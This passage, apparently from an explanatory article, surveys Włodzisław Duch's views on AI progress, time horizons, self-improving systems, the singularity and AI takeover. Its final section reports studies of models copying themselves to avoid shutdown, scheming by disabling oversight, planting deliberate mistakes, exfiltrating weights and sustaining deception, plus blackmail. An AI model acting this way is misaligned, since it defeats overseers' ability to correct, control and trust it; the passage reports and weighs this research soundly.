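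Duch has also said that half of progress comes from new algorithms. Published estimates vary widely. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but calls the estimates "incredibly uncertain". If, in a year, compute grew fourfold and better methods cut the amount needed to a quarter, each would contribute half of the progress. With the same growth in compute, methods would contribute 44% if they cut the amount needed to a third, and 62% if they cut it to a tenth. Half is therefore a reasonable guess on this measure, although Epoch AI counts better data as well as better algorithms.

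Other estimates are lower. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary summary, attributes 5% to 40% of progress to new algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that improvements to the basic design, apart from the transformer with well-chosen settings, have probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. It treats better data and the handling of longer texts separately.

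None of these estimates measures the contribution of ideas from the brain. When projected to the leading models of 2025, 91% of the algorithmic gains come from the transformer and "Chinchilla", a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, according to the EA Crux summary. Researchers derived Chinchilla by measuring how models improve as they grow. Even if Duch is right about the half, most of that half probably has little to do with neuroscience.

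### The time-horizon trend

Duch uses METR's time horizon to gauge the pace of progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In December 2025, Duch put GPT-5's horizon at 2.25 to 4.5 hours and said that the doubling time for AI horizons had been under 7 months for six years. He did not use the trend to predict dates.

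The following calculation is not Duch's. If the horizon was 2 hours 15 minutes in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and doubles every 7 months, it reaches 40 hours, a working week, in January 2028 and 167 hours, roughly a working month, around March 2029. Starting from 4.5 hours makes both dates 7 months earlier. All these dates fall within or just before his "2027-2030?" range, but he has not said that he derived it this way.

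Progress has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. The 7-month trend would have given about 10 hours by then. At the new pace, the horizon would pass 40 hours in January 2027 and 167 hours around September 2027, a year and a half sooner than under the old trend.

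The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because METR was running out of old tasks and used new, harder ones for the newer figures. When the longest horizon was 12 hours, foxphilip noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was close to the most METR could measure, so the latest results were especially uncertain.

A time horizon also does not measure AGI, whichever doubling time is right. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, a much narrower range than AGI covers. The measure also allows for failure half the time, a rate few employers would accept. No particular length marks the arrival of AGI, and results depend heavily on the task. In April 2026, METR reported that AI agents could already complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

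Longer horizons do not translate directly into more useful work either. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that estimate.

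## Whether he expects a technological singularity

The word "singularity" covers at least three separate ideas. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each generation arrives sooner than the last. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote about a point after which the future becomes unpredictable, because people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, and in 2005 he predicted a singularity by 2045.

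Duch is not known to have used "singularity", or the Polish "osobliwość", for the future of AI. Other Polish scholars do use the term. Palm, in *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*, a paper on Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, divides the concept into convergent, existential and forecasting singularities. Duch has made statements that bear on all three of the older ideas, but he has not combined them into a position.

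### An intelligence explosion

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people could, and those machines would design even better ones.

Whether AI's improvement of itself keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. On paper, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, the next one takes 18 months and progress slows, even though AI is still improving AI.

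Duch put "Superintelligence and exponential growth" on the agenda of two lectures in late 2025. An intelligence explosion would require faster than exponential growth, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. But he also showed his audiences several systems that improve themselves, and in Poznań he described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as "continuous self-improvement".

One of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is partly named after a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so in May 2025 the company Sakana AI and its academic partners used tests instead. They started with a coding agent, an LLM plus a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits its own program, and the system scores each new version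 on programming problems and archives promising ones as parents for later versions. The best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

The LLM inside the agent stayed the same, and people chose the tests and wrote the rules for the archive. The gains did compound to some extent, because a better coding agent was also better at editing itself. When the researchers froze the part that makes the edits, the agents made less progress. However, the fixed LLM limits how far the gains can compound.

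The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and colleagues published in October 2025, changes how the system chooses parents. An agent with a high score can have poor descendants, so this version judges each agent by how well its descendants perform. That makes the search more efficient, but the system still edits only the agent's program, and people still supply the LLM and the tests.

Liu and colleagues describe ASI-Arch, a system that designs neural networks, in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025). Its LLM agents propose a new form of linear attention, which takes less compute than the standard attention step in transformers, then write the code, train a small model and study the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 hours of GPU time and found 106 designs that Liu and colleagues call state of the art.

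On his December slide, Duch repeated the paper's claims that the pace of AI research is "linearly bounded by human cognitive capacity" and that ASI-Arch is the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. These are two of the paper's boldest claims, and readers could easily take them for his own. Below them he listed a book he co-edited in 2011 on meta-learning, in which programs search for good ways to learn, so he probably saw ASI-Arch as a continuation of that work.

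The label "superintelligence" is hard to justify. People chose the problem, the starting design and the way of scoring results, and each experiment used only about 11 GPU hours on average. The researchers did not use the 106 designs to build better LLMs for running the search, so the gains did not compound. They reported that the number of discoveries rose roughly in proportion to computing time.

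Duch also presented systems that come closer to a closed loop of self-improvement. Self-Adapting Language Models, a method from June 2025, lets a model write its own training data and make lasting changes to its parameters. AlphaChip designs layouts for the Google processors that run AI, although Duch described AI there as "a partner helping humans". Designing and manufacturing a new chip also takes far longer than editing a program, so each cycle of improvement is slow.

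### Bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a strong case that when a process needs several inputs that cannot easily replace one another, the one that is hardest to improve becomes the bottleneck. If AI made 90% of the work in a research project instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only ten times faster. Making the AI better at that 90% would not speed it up further. For AI research, the slow part could be training runs, which need chips and electricity however clever the researcher is.

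An example Duch himself presented in December illustrates the problem. An AI system designed and ran cognitive science studies with human volunteers, then wrote the papers. Each project took 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, but paying the volunteers cost about $4,500. Making the AI free would have cut the total cost by less than 3%. Duch also showed that Google's AI co-scientist took two days to reach a hypothesis about gene transfer that had taken people two years. But those two years included laboratory experiments, and the AI did none.

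Duch has a partial answer, since he expects robots to automate many laboratory tasks. Robots would remove some of the human labour but could not make cells grow faster. Bottlenecks in AI research may be easier to remove, because most of its experiments run on computers and better methods can reduce the computation each experiment needs. The argument shows that automating most research would not necessarily cause an explosion, but it does not prove that one is impossible. Aghion and his co-authors also described conditions that could produce runaway growth.

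History offers some support for the other side. *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence and economic growth from the perspective of the technological singularity"), a chapter in a Polish collection, divides the human past into five eras, starting with a cognitive revolution about 70,000 years ago, followed by farming about 10,000 years ago, science around 1550, industry around 1800 and digital technology around 1980. According to the chapter, each revolution made civilisation develop at least ten times faster. Earlier bottlenecks were therefore overcome, though sometimes only after thousands of years. However, five hand-picked turning points are weak evidence that a sixth will follow, and the chapter itself describes the dates as conventional.

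Duch has not said that self-improving AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, which would require superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. In October 2025 he listed superintelligence after AGI but gave no date for it. His slides show that he takes self-improvement seriously, but not how fast he expects it to happen.

### A horizon for prediction

Duch comes closest to the idea of a singularity when he talks about the unknown. At the end of his December 2025 lecture he told his audience they were at the "turning point of human history" and entering "completely uncharted territory". He had used the Polish equivalent of the second phrase in his course slides that summer. In November he compared the coming technology to a tsunami.

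These phrases are much weaker than Vinge's claim. Uncharted territory has not been mapped yet, whereas Vinge thought people could not map it at all. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to end the human era and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Duch's range for AGI also ends in 2030, but there is no sign that he took it from Vinge.

In both sets of slides, Duch followed the phrase with lines about digital intelligent beings, and asked what they and people would teach each other. The unknown he had in mind was therefore at least partly about living with such beings. In asking this, he also assumed that people would still be there to teach and learn.

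He has an argument that could support a stronger claim. In his course slides, Duch wrote that people cannot combine knowledge from very large numbers of sources. Understanding how the physical world, the mind and culture relate to one another might take more factors and more complex reasoning than people can manage. According to a machine-made summary of his interview with mk_thisisit, he said that AI can work in spaces with many dimensions and lives in a completely different internal world. If people cannot follow such a system's reasoning, they will struggle to predict what it does next.

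Some things would still be predictable. A weak chess player cannot guess a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win. Duch also seems to think prediction is still possible, because he continues to make predictions about the period he calls uncharted. In *Digital Intelligent Conscious Beings*, his slides for a conference in China that December, Duch (2025) called consciousness in the most advanced AI "inevitable" and wrote that people would resist accepting it more than they had resisted the idea of conscious animals.

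### A merger of people and machines

Duch sounded closest to Kurzweil before ChatGPT was released. In the December lecture where he said the road to "Humanity+" might not be long, Science in Poland reported that he also said humanity was on the threshold of "superhuman enhancement". He said people were moving from animal life to a virtual world of their own making.

He was more doubtful in the mk_thisisit interview, probably in 2023. According to the summary, he thought it would be very difficult to feed information directly into a brain in a form it could interpret as information about the world. He saw more promise in reading commands from the brain of a paralysed person. Scalp electrodes pick up a mixture of signals, but cortical implants allow much better control. He mentioned an experiment in which researchers stimulated a monkey's motor cortex to transfer a skill another monkey had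 learned, but he still thought extensive cooperation between brains and computers was far off.

These views are compatible if enhancement means something more modest than a merger, such as the brain stimulation he discussed in the earlier lecture, which does not require sending complex knowledge into the brain. The change in emphasis is still large, from a road that "may not be that long" to a distant future. Part of the difference may come from the summarising, since one record is a reporter's summary and the other is machine-generated.

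By late 2025 Duch wrote in his slides that "mind transfer and direct communication are unlikely for many reasons", though he did not list the reasons. He therefore doubted the most ambitious form of merger, in which a person's mind moves to a computer. He had already said in the interview that an artificial system can have backup copies, while a full copy of a human being is biologically out of reach.

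He became more interested in a looser connection. Studies that record two brains at once show that their activity synchronises more when people understand each other well. In his November slides, Duch asked whether long discussions could synchronise brains with LLMs in a similar way. This would connect a person and a machine closely while leaving them as separate minds.

### Whether AI would seize power

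In the mk_thisisit interview, Duch reportedly said that AI has no inherent reason to take over the world. He thought the danger came from people. AI was already excellent at strategic games, and armies were giving drones and tanks more autonomy, so people might use AI to fight wars that they could not then stop. They could also use it to manipulate public opinion with fake news.

He allowed for one exception. A system might not mind being switched off if people can later restore it, much as people do not mind falling asleep. But if it developed an instinct for self-preservation, it might persuade people not to switch it off.

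In his 2025 course slides, Duch presented evidence of something like that instinct. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2024), two freely available LLMs made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Duch wrote that systems that copied themselves to avoid being shut down could become an uncontrolled population.

On the same slide he described research by Meinke and colleagues (2024) on scheming, in which an AI pursues a goal while hiding what it is doing. Some models deliberately put subtle mistakes in their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy their own parameters to another server. OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. Duch commented that such models may decide that people are an obstacle to their goal. The researchers had told the models to pursue their goals firmly and placed them in artificial situations,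 so the results show what models can do more than how often they would do it in ordinary use.

Two versions of a list of dangers in Duch's course slides also suggest a change. The list comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In one version, he explains power-seeking as governments and companies pursuing economic advantage, which fits his earlier emphasis on people. In the other, it means striving for dominance and control, and he comments on a 2023 story about a military drone that turned on its operator in a simulation. He marks the story as fake but writes that it is now plausible, citing blackmail and scheming.

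His view therefore shifted but did not reverse. He now gives more weight to what AI might do by itself, and wrote in the course slides that controlling systems much cleverer than people would require new ideas. In *Digital Intelligent Beings*, a July lecture in Rome, Duch (2025) asked whether developers could adapt AI fully to human preferences without harming its creativity. In December he asked whether people should be more afraid that AI will turn against them, or that they will turn against AI and let others enslave them. He also warned about armies of cheap autonomous robots. In May 2026, he said the goal was to create helpful agents "but stay in control".

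He also lists self-preservation and scheming among the "mind-like" features of AI agents, alongside empathy-related abilities and self-reflection. Safety researchers mainly see a model that hides its intentions as a warning, but Duch also sees it as a sign that something like a mind is emerging. He has not said how likely he thinks it is that people will lose control of AI.

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, is much more pessimistic. He thinks that if anyone builds AGI, humanity will probably lose control of it, and that superintelligence would make this even more likely. Growiec points out that researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that an AGI would act in humanity's long-term interest, or even whether this alignment problem has a solution.

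Growiec's argument does not depend on AI craving power, because an AI with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, which both help it achieve that goal. Duch's remark that AI has no reason to want the Earth does not answer this, although his later comment about people standing in the way describes the same problem. In November 2025 he showed his audience a letter to humanity in which a GPT-5 chatbot promised that AI systems would work with people and would not accumulate power. Given the evidence on his own slides about scheming, such a promise provides very little assurance.
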